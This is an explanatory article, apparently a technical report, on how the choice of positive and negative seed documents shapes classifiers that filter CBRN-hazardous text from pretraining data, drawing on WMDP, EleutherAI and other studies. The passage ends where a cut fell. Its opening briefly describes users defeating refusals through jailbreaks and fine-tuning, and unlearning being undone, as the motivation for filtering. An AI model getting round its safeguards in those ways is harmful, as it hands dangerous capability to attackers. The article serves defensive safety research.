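# How the choice of seed documents shapes what a hazardous-text classifier learns

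## What a hazardous-text classifier is and what seed documents do

A hazardous-text classifier is a model that scores how likely a document is to contain knowledge that a developer has defined as dangerous, usually about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers run it over the pretraining corpus, the very large body of text from which a language model first learns, and remove the documents that score too high. The classifier itself learns from seed documents, which are example texts labelled hazardous (positives) or harmless (negatives). It learns whatever features distinguish the two sets, which may or may not be the features that make a text hazardous.

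### Why developers filter before training

Most safeguards leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop the model from revealing it. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or screen what users type and what the model returns. Users get around both with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat the safeguard. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can also remove refusals by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new text. Unlearning methods try to erase the knowledge from a finished model, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites many studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning defeated these methods.

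Filtering the training corpus keeps a model from learning hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study from the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, argues that even a fully jailbroken model will be of little help with a subject it never learned. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter without the developer knowing.

Rathi and Radford measured the difference using medicine as a harmless stand-in, because their models were too small to show real dangerous capabilities. They trained models on text with the medical material removed, then fine-tuned them on medical text and counted how much each needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, a model whose filter had replaced individual medical tokens (words or pieces of words) with a blank marker needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with a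 leading unlearning method. A model whose filter had removed whole documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearning model. Whole-document filtering is more common, so the smaller figure is more relevant here.

Better seed documents will not remove every limitation of filtering. EleutherAI found that models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous-domain information well when it was in the prompt. In the 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the safety document that accompanied the model's release, OpenAI described filtering as an additional layer of defence and wrote that it cannot by itself deal with harms that depend on context.

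### Why a written definition is not enough

Three invented documents serve as examples. The first is a routine virology paper, full of laboratory vocabulary but useless to anyone planning harm. The second is a news story about school closures that mentions a pandemic. The third is a casually written forum post that contains hazardous detail. A biosecurity specialist with a good written definition of hazard could sort all three in a few minutes.

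There are too many documents for specialists to read them all. EleutherAI had to screen more than 400 million to train models that are small by current standards. A specialist reading one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need over 3,300 years to finish. The largest developers face far more text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that European Union law requires, puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, compared with the 550 billion on which EleutherAI trained each of its models.

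A large language model can replace the specialist because it can read a definition and apply it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built such a classifier on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an Anthropic experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, but judged it too expensive to run over an entire corpus.

Seed documents may have an advantage besides cost, because definitions leave some cases open. A laboratory method can help both vaccine makers and attackers, and a sentence about "information that would assist" an attacker does not settle whether the virology paper is hazardous. Chen and colleagues suspected that labelled examples capture the nuances of harm better than a prompt does. If they are right, seeds can convey judgements that the author of a definition could not put into words.

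### From definition to removal

The pipeline begins with a written definition of which CBRN content counts as a violation. Chen and colleagues call theirs a constitution.

Next the developer assembles the seed documents. Their labels can come from experts, from the collection that contained the document, or from a large model, which labels only a sample because running it on every document would be too expensive. For their document classifier, Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label about 128,000 documents as medical or not. Roughly three quarters came from academic and reference collections, and the rest were web pages. The classifier, which was cheaper to run, could then classify all the other documents.

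Then comes training, in which an algorithm adjusts the classifier until positives tend to get high scores and negatives low ones. The classifier can be one of several quite different things:

- A bag-of-words model, such as one built with the open-source tool fastText, works from which words and short phrases a document contains and mostly ignores their arrangement. Chen and colleagues put its cost orders of magnitude below that of even a small language model.
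- A fine-tuned encoder, such as ModernBERT, interprets each word in the light of the words on both sides. That helps with a word like "virus", which, as Rathi and Radford note, may belong to virology or to computer security. The large version has 395 million parameters, few enough to run over a great deal of text.
- A prompted large model needs no seeds, because the developer puts the definition in the prompt and asks for a verdict. OpenAI has released open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, that label content against whatever policy the developer supplies.

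Once the classifier is trained, the developer uses it to score the whole corpus. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the virology paper scores 0.70, the forum post 0.60 and the news item 0.05. (The next section explains how the seeds produce such scores.) The developer then picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. A threshold of 0.5 removes both the paper and the post, and a threshold of 0.8 keeps both. A threshold of 0.65 removes the paper and keeps the post, which is the worst possible outcome. No threshold removes the post and keeps the paper, because the classifier scored the paper higher.

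Removal is the last step. It shrinks the training data, but developers can replace what they removed with other text. Chen and colleagues, for example, started from a larger pool so that their filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same number of examples.

### Counting the mistakes

A harmless document that scores above the threshold, like the virology paper when the threshold is 0.5, is a false positive. A hazardous document that scores below it, like the forum post when the threshold is 0.65, is a false negative. False positives lower precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and false negatives lower recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags.

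Suppose a corpus holds a million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, and the filter flags 5,000, including 800 of the hazardous ones. Recall is 80 percent, and 200 hazardous documents remain. Precision is only 16 percent because 4,200 of the flagged documents are harmless, though these are less than half a percent of all the harmless documents. On a test set with 1,000 documents of each kind, the same classifier would wrongly flag about four harmless ones, for a precision above 99 percent. Because hazardous documents are rare in a real corpus, a developer can learn little from precision on a balanced test set about how much harmless text the filter will remove.

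Lowering the threshold generally raises recall and reduces precision. For most experiments, Rathi and Radford set theirs where it maximised F1, a single score that combines the two ratios and is high only when both are. They also found that a poor classifier could still make an effective filter if they lowered the threshold and trained the model with enough computing power. How much precision a developer can give up depends on what the false positives are. Losing 4,200 random web pages has almost no effect on a model, but losing 4,200 virology papers could make it noticeably worse at virology.

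### What the classifier never receives

When developers train a classifier on seed documents, they use the written definition of hazardous text only to choose and label the seeds. The classifier learns from the documents and their labels, and nothing in them identifies hazard as the reason for the labels. The seeds are a sample that stands in for the definition, so the classifier can learn accidental patterns in the sample as well as the hazard the developer meant it to detect.

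If every positive comes from a virology journal and every negative from news sites and forums, a classifier can separate the two sets perfectly by the abstracts, reference lists and laboratory vocabulary. These features are false cues, meaning that they separate the positives from the negatives but have nothing to do with hazard. The classifier will score the routine virology paper high because it looks like the positives, and the forum post low because it looks like the negatives. This is the same wrong ranking as in the threshold example, and it occurs even if every label is correct.

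An ordinary test may not reveal the problem. If the developer tests the classifier on held-back seeds, the false cue works there too and the results look excellent. The failure appears only under distribution shift, when the documents the classifier is later run on differ from those used to train or test it. Chen and colleagues suspected distribution shift when the classifier that scored best on model-written test documents did not help filter real ones.

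Developers can take some precautions during training. Rathi and Radford left the underlying language model unchanged and fitted only a linear layer on top of it, partly to make the classifier less likely to learn such spurious correlations. This restricts which cues the classifier can use, but it cannot help much when the false cue is a simple one, such as the presence of a reference list.

A developer wants to remove any text that makes the model more capable of dangerous work, but the label records only whether a text contains dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that some texts raise a capability without containing the knowledge, and that some texts containing it have little effect. The label was a good enough proxy on their medical task, but medicine is a broad subject with its own vocabulary, and a narrow hazard within biology may be harder to distinguish.

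### What developers disclose

Several large developers report filtering their training data for safety, and some name CBRN. Very little is public about how they do it.

OpenAI has been the most specific about the purpose. For GPT-4o, it named CBRN among the categories that its moderation tool and safety classifiers screened out. In 2025 it reused those CBRN filters for its open-weight gpt-oss models, with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, reports that the company also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

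EleutherAI complained in 2025 that no model provider had described its filtering method, how much data it removed or the measured effect on the model. Chen and colleagues published much of this information in August 2025, but it concerned a research experiment. They refer readers to an earlier Anthropic paper for details of the classifier.

The 2026 documents have not filled the gap. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it gives is to reduce personal information. OpenAI's EU summary for the same model describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety" and mentions keyword rules and classifiers only in connection with illegal content. The corresponding passage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "deduplication and classification" but does not explain what the classification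 was for. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, refers to safety filtering and gives pornographic, violent and child-abuse material as examples, but does not mention weapons knowledge. For training data, the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to an earlier model.

Meta counts data filtering among the protections for its Muse Spark model. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), it declines to detail all of its chemical and biological safeguards, saying that disclosure would weaken them. That reason applies better to a screen on live requests than to a data filter that has already run. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, gave Goldman (2025) a less flattering explanation in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*: companies fear competitors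 and copyright claims.

The models still had a good deal of hazardous capability after this filtering. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and Meta placed Muse Spark 1.1 at its "high risk" level for that domain before other safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether the filters were narrow by design, whether poorly chosen seeds let hazardous text through, or whether the models inferred the missing knowledge from the remaining text. They would need the seeds to find out, and none of the 2026 data sections identifies any. Outsiders can examine the training data in some detail only for classifiers from research projects, chiefly EleutherAI's on biosecurity and Rathi and Radford's on medicine.

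## How the two seed sets determine a document's score

An ideal classifier's score for a document depends on how common such documents are among the positives and among the negatives. Hazard affects the score only if it changes one of those two frequencies. A developer can therefore reverse the ranking of two documents by changing only the negatives.

### The density ratio

Write p₊(x) for the probability of drawing document x from wherever the positives came from, and p₋(x) for the probability of drawing it from wherever the negatives came from. Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of each and picks one document at random. Before anyone reads it, the chance that it is a positive is one half. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that it is a positive, given its text:

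s(x) = ½p₊(x) / (½p₊(x) + ½p₋(x)) = p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + p₋(x))

Statisticians call a classifier that returns exactly this probability Bayes-optimal. *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024), a paper on estimating probability densities, derives this probability in the same way.

Ordinary training pushes a classifier towards this formula. The usual penalty, called logistic loss, is −log s for a positive and −log(1 − s) for a negative. For documents like x, the average penalty is proportional to −p₊(x) log s − p₋(x) log(1 − s). It is smallest where p₊(x)/s = p₋(x)/(1 − s), and solving for s gives the formula.

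Dividing top and bottom by p₋(x) gives a simpler form:

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p₊(x) / p₋(x)

The density ratio r is how many times as probable a document is among the positives as among the negatives. A ratio of 1 gives a score of 0.5, a ratio of 9 gives 0.9, and a ratio of 999 gives 0.999. The score always rises with the ratio, so the classifier ranks documents by density ratio.

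Unequal numbers of seeds change the scores but not this ranking. The odds s/(1 − s) then equal r multiplied by the number of positive seeds per negative seed. *E-valuator* (2025), a statistical method for checking the work of AI agents, uses this relation to recover the ratio by training a classifier and dividing out the class proportions.

### Which positives count most

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows how ranking documents by density ratio affects a filter. Its experiments concern text quality, not hazard. Many developers train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web text, then keep the web documents that score highest. A hazard filter uses the same scoring formula but removes the high-scoring documents.

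A document's score depends on p₋ as much as on p₊. The highest scores go to documents that are likely among the positives and unlikely among the negatives. A document can be entirely typical of the positives and still get a middling score if it is also typical of the negatives. Developers commonly overlook this when they assume that a quality filter selects web documents that resemble the good set.

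To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on narrower and narrower selections of top-scoring web text and measured how well each model predicted the text of the good set. If narrower selections resembled the good set more closely, the predictions should have kept improving. For most of the good sets, they improved and then got worse. For two of them, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the narrowest selections predicted the good set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

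The researchers then divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by the classifier's scores. As the selection narrowed, predictions kept improving on the top-scoring tenth and got much worse on the bottom tenth. The classifier was in effect filtering its own positive examples, since those very different from the negative ones determined what it selected and those that resembled web text had little influence.

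This helped the quality filter, because good-set documents that resemble ordinary web text are probably the weaker ones. But reading like an ordinary web page is no reason to discount a hazardous document. If the result carries over, a classifier trained against web pages will score plainly written hazardous text lowest among the positives.

The density ratio also reflects unintended differences between the seed sets. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web documents, and the classifier trained on them gave short documents high scores. Filtering OpenOrca by length did not remove this bias, but choosing negatives that matched the shorter lengths did.

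### One classifier, three sets of negatives

To calculate the effect of the negatives, suppose a classifier records only whether a document has virus vocabulary (V), journal style (J) and hazardous detail (H). The table gives invented figures for the share of documents with each feature, among the positives and among three possible sets of negatives.

| Seed set | V | J | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
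| Random web pages | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| General biology papers | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary virology papers | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The classifier is a naive Bayes model, which treats the features as independent within each set and so multiplies their probabilities. Real features are not independent, but assuming independence lets the reader check every step.

Of the three documents from the previous section, the routine virology paper has V and J but not H. The pandemic news story has only V. The hazardous forum post has only H, because in this version its author uses no virus vocabulary.

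For the virology paper, p₊ is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.3724, where 0.40 is the share of positives without hazardous detail. Among random web pages, p₋ is 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.999 = 0.0005994. The ratio is about 621, and the score is 621/622, or 0.998. The same steps give the other eight results:

| Document | Random web pages | General biology papers | Ordinary virology papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology paper (V, J) | r = 621, s = 0.998 | r = 3.84, s = 0.79 | r = 0.42, s = 0.30 |
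| Pandemic news (V) | r = 0.39, s = 0.28 | r = 3.84, s = 0.79 | r = 0.42, s = 0.30 |
| Forum post (H) | r = 0.63, s = 0.39 | r = 3.33, s = 0.77 | r = 12, s = 0.92 |

The positives and the threshold of 0.5 are the same in all three cases. With the first set of negatives, the filter removes only the harmless paper. With the second, it removes all three documents, and with the third, it removes only the hazardous post.

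When the negative seeds are random web pages, virus vocabulary multiplies a document's ratio by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, and journal style multiplies it by 0.98/0.03, or about 33. The absence of hazardous detail only reduces the ratio to 0.40 of its value, so the virology paper gets a very high ratio even though it is harmless. Hazardous detail is the strongest single cue, with a factor of 600. The forum post has it, but lacking virus vocabulary multiplies the post's ratio by 0.051 and lacking journal style by 0.021, which brings 600 down to 0.63. The news story, which has virus vocabulary but not journal style, comes last.

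When the comparison set is general biology papers, journal style no longer affects the score, because 98 percent of both sets have it. The paper and the news story differed only in style, so they now get the same score. The paper's score falls because it loses a factor of 33. The news story's score rises a lot, because its informal style no longer counts against it and its virus vocabulary still multiplies its ratio by 9.5. The post's informal style no longer counts against it either, so its score also rises, but its lack of virus vocabulary still lowers the score. As a result, the only hazardous document of the three scores just below the two harmless ones.

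Ordinary virology papers are hard negatives, which are harmless documents chosen because they closely resemble the positives. They match the positives in vocabulary and style, so only hazardous detail separates the two sets. A document's ratio is multiplied by 12 if it contains hazardous detail and by 0.42 if it doesn't. The post moves to the top, and the scores of the other two documents fall to 0.30.

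Ranking documents only by their resemblance to the positives would not have found the post, whichever of these negatives were used, because p₊ is higher for the news story (0.0076) than for the post (0.0006).

A drawback of hard negatives is that the seeds would do very little to determine how a real classifier scores most of the web. Neither the positives nor the virology papers contain anything like a recipe or a football report, so p₊ and p₋ are both close to zero for such pages and their ratio is almost arbitrary. The example doesn't show this problem because the naive Bayes model, which gives a recipe 0.30, has only three features. A real classifier has far more. A later section covers experiments that vary the negatives, which bear on how to balance the two problems.

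### Why a trained classifier falls short of the ideal

The formula describes a classifier with unlimited seeds and perfect training. A real classifier estimates the ratio from a finite sample, and its estimate is poor when the positives and negatives are very different, even if it separates the two sets almost perfectly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*.

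The demonstration used two bell curves, one extremely narrow and one broad, and a classifier with a single adjustable number. After training on 10,000 samples, that number was still far from its correct value. More data helped very slowly, since the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

Rhodes and colleagues measured the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over the positives. They found that estimates of the ratio typically became unreliable when the gap exceeded about 20 nats. In the invented example, the positives are about 10 nats from random web pages, 4 from general biology papers and 1 from ordinary virology papers. Three features are enough to produce the gap of 10 nats, and real documents differ in thousands of ways.

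The invented example also shows why high accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier has learned to recognise hazardous detail. Against random web pages, a classifier that used only journal style would label 97.5 percent of the seeds correctly, while the ideal classifier, which uses all three features, would label 98.6 percent correctly. Learning to recognise hazardous detail therefore improves accuracy very little, and with few seeds or a short training run the classifier may hardly learn it at all.

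As a remedy, Rhodes and colleagues propose building a chain of intermediate datasets between the two extremes, estimating the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplying the results. Neighbouring datasets are harder to tell apart than the extremes, so the classifier has to learn finer distinctions. The researchers tested this on images and synthetic data, not hazardous text, but their diagnosis applies to any classifier whose negatives are too easy.

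### What a score means when hazard is rare

A score of 0.999 is the probability that a document is hazardous in a collection where half the documents are positives. Hazardous documents are much rarer in a pretraining corpus, so the same score implies a lower probability there. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, the prior odds of hazard are 1 to 999. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the density ratio, which is about 1,000 for a score of 0.999, so a document with that score has roughly even odds of being hazardous.

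Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the general correction. Multiply the probability of each class by its share in the new data divided by its share in the training data, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For a classifier trained on equal numbers, this reduces to a formula that *Homepage2Vec* (2022), a system for sorting websites by topic, also uses:

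corrected probability = s / (s + k(1 − s))

Here k is the number of harmless documents for each hazardous one. With k = 999, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.50, and a score of 0.9 becomes less than 0.01.

The correction doesn't change how documents are ranked, so its effect on a filter is the same as moving the threshold. A developer who chooses the threshold by trial and error doesn't need it. It matters to anyone who reads a score as a probability or assumes that 0.5 is a natural threshold.

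To use the formula, a developer needs to know what share of documents is hazardous. Saerens and colleagues estimate this share from the classifier's own scores by correcting the scores, averaging them to get a new share, and repeating until the estimate stops changing. On artificial data in which the true share was 10 percent, the method gave 14.7 percent. Using this estimate raised the classifier's accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, compared with 94.0 percent using the true share. But an estimate that is off by nearly five percentage points would be useless for a hazard whose true share is 0.1 percent.

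The correction also assumes that the seeds and the corpus differ only in their proportions of positives and negatives, so the developer must have picked seeds by label alone, not by content. Hard negatives break this assumption because a developer who picks virology papers as negatives has picked them by content. The forum post's ratio of 12 compares the positives with virology papers, so no base rate for the whole web can turn it into a probability of hazard.

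Rarity also lowers precision, as in the previous section's example of a million documents. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the relation for a filter with recall r̂ and false positive rate f (the share of harmless documents that it flags), when a share π of the corpus is the target:

precision = πr̂ / (πr̂ + (1 − π)f)

In an illustration from a search for web pages in rare languages, only 10,000 of 100 billion pages are in the target language. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the other pages collects about 10 million wrong pages along with 9,900 correct ones.

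Their real crawl went nearly as badly. The classifiers had average F1 scores above 90 percent on held-out test sets, but for many of the less common languages, human judges found that only around 5 percent of the collected text was in the right language. Half of the text collected as Oromo, a language of East Africa, was English sentences that repeated the word "essay", because the word's letter sequences are common in Oromo. This otherwise harmless quirk in the classifier caused many errors because English is so much more common on the web than Oromo.

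*How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes a tradeoff in giving a rare class more weight in training. The extra weight stops the common classes from overwhelming the rare one, but the classifier may then depend on a few shallow features that also appear as noise in real data.

Hazardous text at one document in a thousand is far more common than text in these languages, but the filter still needs a very low false positive rate. For half of the flagged documents to be hazardous at 80 percent recall, it must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless document in 1,250. A small test set cannot confirm a rate that low. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore calculates precision from the low end of the confidence interval for recall and the high end of the interval for the false positive rate. If a hazard classifier flags none of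 1,000 harmless test documents, its true false positive rate could still be 0.38 percent by the interval that *SITO* uses. At one hazardous document per thousand, precision could then be as low as 21 percent, even with perfect recall.

A first-stage filter that takes little compute can raise the share of hazardous documents before the classifier runs. EleutherAI's two-stage pipeline sends the classifier only the 8.42 percent of pretraining documents that contain enough listed keywords. If every hazardous document passed the filter, a rate of one hazardous document per thousand would rise to about twelve per thousand. The harmless documents that remain also contain the keywords, so the classifier has to separate the two groups by other features.

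### When the negatives contain hidden positives

Developers rarely check every negative. If they draw negatives at random from the web or from a journal archive, some will be hazardous. Suppose that a share e of the negatives follows the same distribution as the positives. The negatives' density is then (1 − e)p₋(x) + e·p₊(x). Dividing p₊(x) by this, and then dividing top and bottom by p₋(x), gives the new ratio:

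r / ((1 − e) + e·r)

This ratio still rises whenever r rises, so the ranking of documents does not change. But the ratio cannot exceed 1/e, because even the most distinctive positive now has similar documents among the negatives. If 10 percent of the negatives are hidden positives, the ratio cannot exceed 10, which limits the score to 0.91.

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, prove a more general version that also allows harmless examples among the positives. Their motivating problem was a nuclear detector for which nobody could obtain a pure sample of neutrons or of gamma rays. They show that the clean and contaminated ratios offer the same trade-offs between missed positives and false alarms, as long as the two shares of wrong labels add up to less than 1, but the threshold for a given trade-off changes. In the invented example with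 virology negatives, the forum post has a ratio of 12. If 10 percent of those negatives are hidden positives, the ratio drops to 5.7 and the score from 0.92 to 0.85, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 no longer removes the post. A threshold of 0.5 is the exception because it corresponds to a ratio of 1, which hidden positives don't change.

Contamination does the most harm among the highest-scoring documents. Against clean random web pages, a hazardous virology paper with all three features has a ratio of 931,000 and the routine virology paper has a ratio of 621, a difference of about 1,500 times. If one web page in a thousand is a hidden positive, the ratios fall to 999 and 383. The hazardous paper still ranks higher, but the scores are 0.9990 and 0.9974, and a classifier trained on a limited sample could easily rank them in the wrong order.

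All of this assumes that the wrong labels are random. Blanchard and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that depend on a document's features. Harmless documents that end up in a set of biosecurity positives will mostly be virology papers, not random web pages, so the guarantee about the ranking does not cover them, and they teach the classifier that virology itself is hazardous.

### Learning from positives and unlabelled text

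A developer with no reliable negatives can treat the problem as positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data are some known positives and many unlabelled documents that may be positive or negative. Elkan and Noto (2008) showed in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that this works under the assumption that the known positives are selected completely at random from all positives, so that every true positive has the same chance, c, of having been labelled.

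Train a classifier to predict which documents have labels. A document has a label only if it is a positive and someone selected it, so

P(labelled | x) = P(positive | x) × P(labelled | positive, x) = P(positive | x) × c

Dividing a document's score by c gives the probability the developer wanted. The undivided scores still rank documents correctly, and none should exceed c. A developer can estimate c as the classifier's average score on known positives held back from training.

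Elkan and Noto tested the idea on protein records. Their positives were 2,453 records from a specialised database of proteins that work across cell membranes, and their unlabelled set was 4,906 records from a general database. Earlier manual work had found 348 positives in the unlabelled set, about 7 percent. They compared classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive outranks a random negative. A classifier trained with every label correct reached 0.991, and one trained to separate the known positives from the unlabelled records, including the 348 positives among them, reached 0.990.

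This is encouraging for a developer who uses unchecked web pages as negatives, but the assumption of random selection is much harder to meet. If all the positives come from one virology journal, a hazardous paper in that journal had some chance of becoming a seed, while a hazardous forum post had none. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) argue that real data often violate the assumption. They give the example of medical records, which list a diagnosis only for patients who went to a doctor. They replace the constant c with a propensity score, the chance that a positive with particular features gets a label.

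In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) express the density of the labelled positives as the density of all true positives multiplied by propensity(x)/c. The classifier's density ratio contains the same factor, so the classifier ranks documents partly by how likely the developer was to collect them. This factor can change the order of the documents, whereas hidden positives only compress the scale of the scores.

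In the invented example, 98 percent of the positives have journal style. Suppose that only half of all hazardous documents do, and that the other features stay the same. With random web pages as negatives, a representative set of positives would raise the forum post's ratio from 0.63 to 15.8 and its score from 0.39 to 0.94. The pandemic news story's score would also rise, from 0.28 to 0.91, because the negatives would still be easy to tell apart from the positives.

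A developer who knew the propensities could easily correct for them. A labelled positive with a one-in-four chance of selection stands for four true positives, so Bekker and colleagues give it a weight of four and subtract the three that are presumably hidden in the unlabelled data. But the propensities are usually unknown, and a developer cannot work them out from the data alone. A document may lack a label because it is harmless or because nobody was likely to select it, and both explanations fit the data equally well. To estimate the propensities, Bekker and colleagues assume that selection depends on only a few features, such as the venue.

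Kumagai and colleagues instead use a confidence rating for each labelled positive, such as the share of annotators who called it positive. The ratings only need to rank the documents correctly, so it doesn't matter if annotators are consistently overconfident.

Both methods require every kind of positive document to have some chance of selection. If hazardous forum posts have a 0.01 chance of selection (their propensity), the developer can give each of the few collected posts a weight of 100. But if the propensity is zero, the developer has no posts to weight and has to find hazardous documents from other sources.

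## Where positive seeds come from and what they contain

Hazardous documents are hard to collect, so a developer may reuse a set that researchers built for unlearning, as EleutherAI did. Unlearning researchers call this set a forget corpus because it represents knowledge that a model should lose. They pair it with a retain corpus, which represents knowledge the model should keep. Some forget corpora consist of scientific papers, some of web pages, and some of text that a language model wrote for the purpose. The documents in each corpus share features other than hazard, and a classifier can learn any of those features.

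### The benchmark behind the published sets

Much of this work goes back to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668.

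The questions are only a proxy, because a public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers. They cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, resembles them or forms one part of them. Experts then removed whatever they considered sensitive, including 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues kept private. Two language models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions are a reasonable measure of what a model knows. But a classifier is applied to documents, and this result does not show that documents related to the public questions resemble documents that contain the removed material.

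Li and colleagues collected WMDP's forget corpora for biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they were unsure that removing chemical knowledge was worth the damage to a model's general ability. The benchmark has no radiological or nuclear questions. A developer who wants to filter all four CBRN domains can therefore get positives from WMDP only for biology.

### Scientific papers

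The biology forget corpus holds 24,453 papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Li and colleagues describe them as papers used to write the benchmark's questions. But even the benchmark's early version had only 1,520 biology questions, or one for every 16 papers, so unless the writers consulted many papers for each question, most of the papers were included for some other reason, probably their subject. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader process, in which the WMDP team chose subfields and then filtered databases for relevant text. EleutherAI notes that the team did not disclose which question came from which paper, so outsiders can't determine how many of the papers were used to write questions.

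Neither description mentions anyone judging a whole paper to be hazardous. A question needs only one fact from a paper, but the positives include the whole paper, with its pages of background, statistics and references. The routine virology paper from the earlier examples could easily be in the corpus.

The questions cover a good deal of ordinary medicine. In the early version, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions, nearly a quarter, concerned viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genetic material into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledged that vectors are valuable for gene therapy, but included them because they thought widespread public access to the information would bring little benefit and could do harm. Developers who use the corpus as positives build this judgement into their classifier, even if they would disagree with it.

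By EleutherAI's count, the biology retain corpus has 66,360 papers on general biology, also from PubMed. Li and colleagues left out every paper in the forget corpus and used keywords to exclude the question topics. The two corpora therefore have the same format and differ mainly in subject, though they overlap somewhat (see a later section). A classifier trained on them could do well by recognising the subject alone.

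Li and colleagues' own unlearning experiment shows how that can go wrong. They used the biology and cybersecurity forget corpora to remove knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and then tested it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its college biology score barely changed, from 65.3 to 64.6 percent, but its virology score fell from 52.4 to 22.9 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Most of what the exam asks about virology is harmless, so the procedure had removed far more than hazardous knowledge.

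The forget corpus was one of several possible causes. The unlearning method also pushed the model away from the benchmark's topic names, and it used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to represent the knowledge to keep. It left out the biology retain corpus because it worked better when the forget and retain texts were very different. As a result, nothing in the training protected harmless virology. The same would be true of a classifier trained on these papers and on encyclopedia articles.

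Another problem, EleutherAI points out, is that almost the entire labelled corpus consists of scientific papers, while the relevant knowledge could also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. Reweighting the papers cannot add the missing types of document. EleutherAI had a model rewrite papers into other formats to address this, which a later section describes.

### Web scrapes

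For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub by keyword for offensive security topics to build the forget corpus and for general computing topics, such as databases and operating systems, to build the retain corpus.

They then had Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, rate the passages in the forget corpus from 0 to 10 and kept only those rated 9 or higher. A high rating required enough technical detail for a reader to carry out an attack. A textbook or list of resources that discussed attacks without such detail did not qualify. So the cybersecurity passages, unlike the biology papers, were checked for hazard, though by a model.

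The check did not produce clean documents. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks and unwanted knowledge, used the cybersecurity corpora as the basis for questions and answers. It reports that many documents looked like text copied from a GitHub project page, with zero to three meaningful sentences among the menus and buttons. Before using the corpora, the researchers had another model estimate how likely each document was to contain anything useful and discarded every document below 85 percent.

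It is unclear why nearly empty pages have a rating of 9. Mixtral may have rated some by their topic, or the released documents may include text from around the passages it rated. Either way, a classifier trained on these positives would be learning largely from website boilerplate.

The menu text does little harm if the negatives also come from GitHub. If they come from Wikipedia, the classifier would give high scores to GitHub pages of every kind, including the retain corpus's pages on databases.

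Zhu and colleagues tested CTFTime, a cybersecurity forget set of scraped text filtered only by length or keywords. They used it to apply the WMDP project's unlearning method to two models, then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mistral-7B's score fell from 50.2 to 4.5 percent, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 75.3 to 1.8 percent. With the WMDP cybersecurity corpus, the scores were 48.2 and 51.8 percent, respectively. The CTFTime text may have contained a lot of ordinary reasoning that the models also needed for mathematics. Zhu and colleagues conclude that unlearning is sensitive to the choice of forget set and that earlier sets depended on careful human work.

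### Do the corpora contain the knowledge they stand for?

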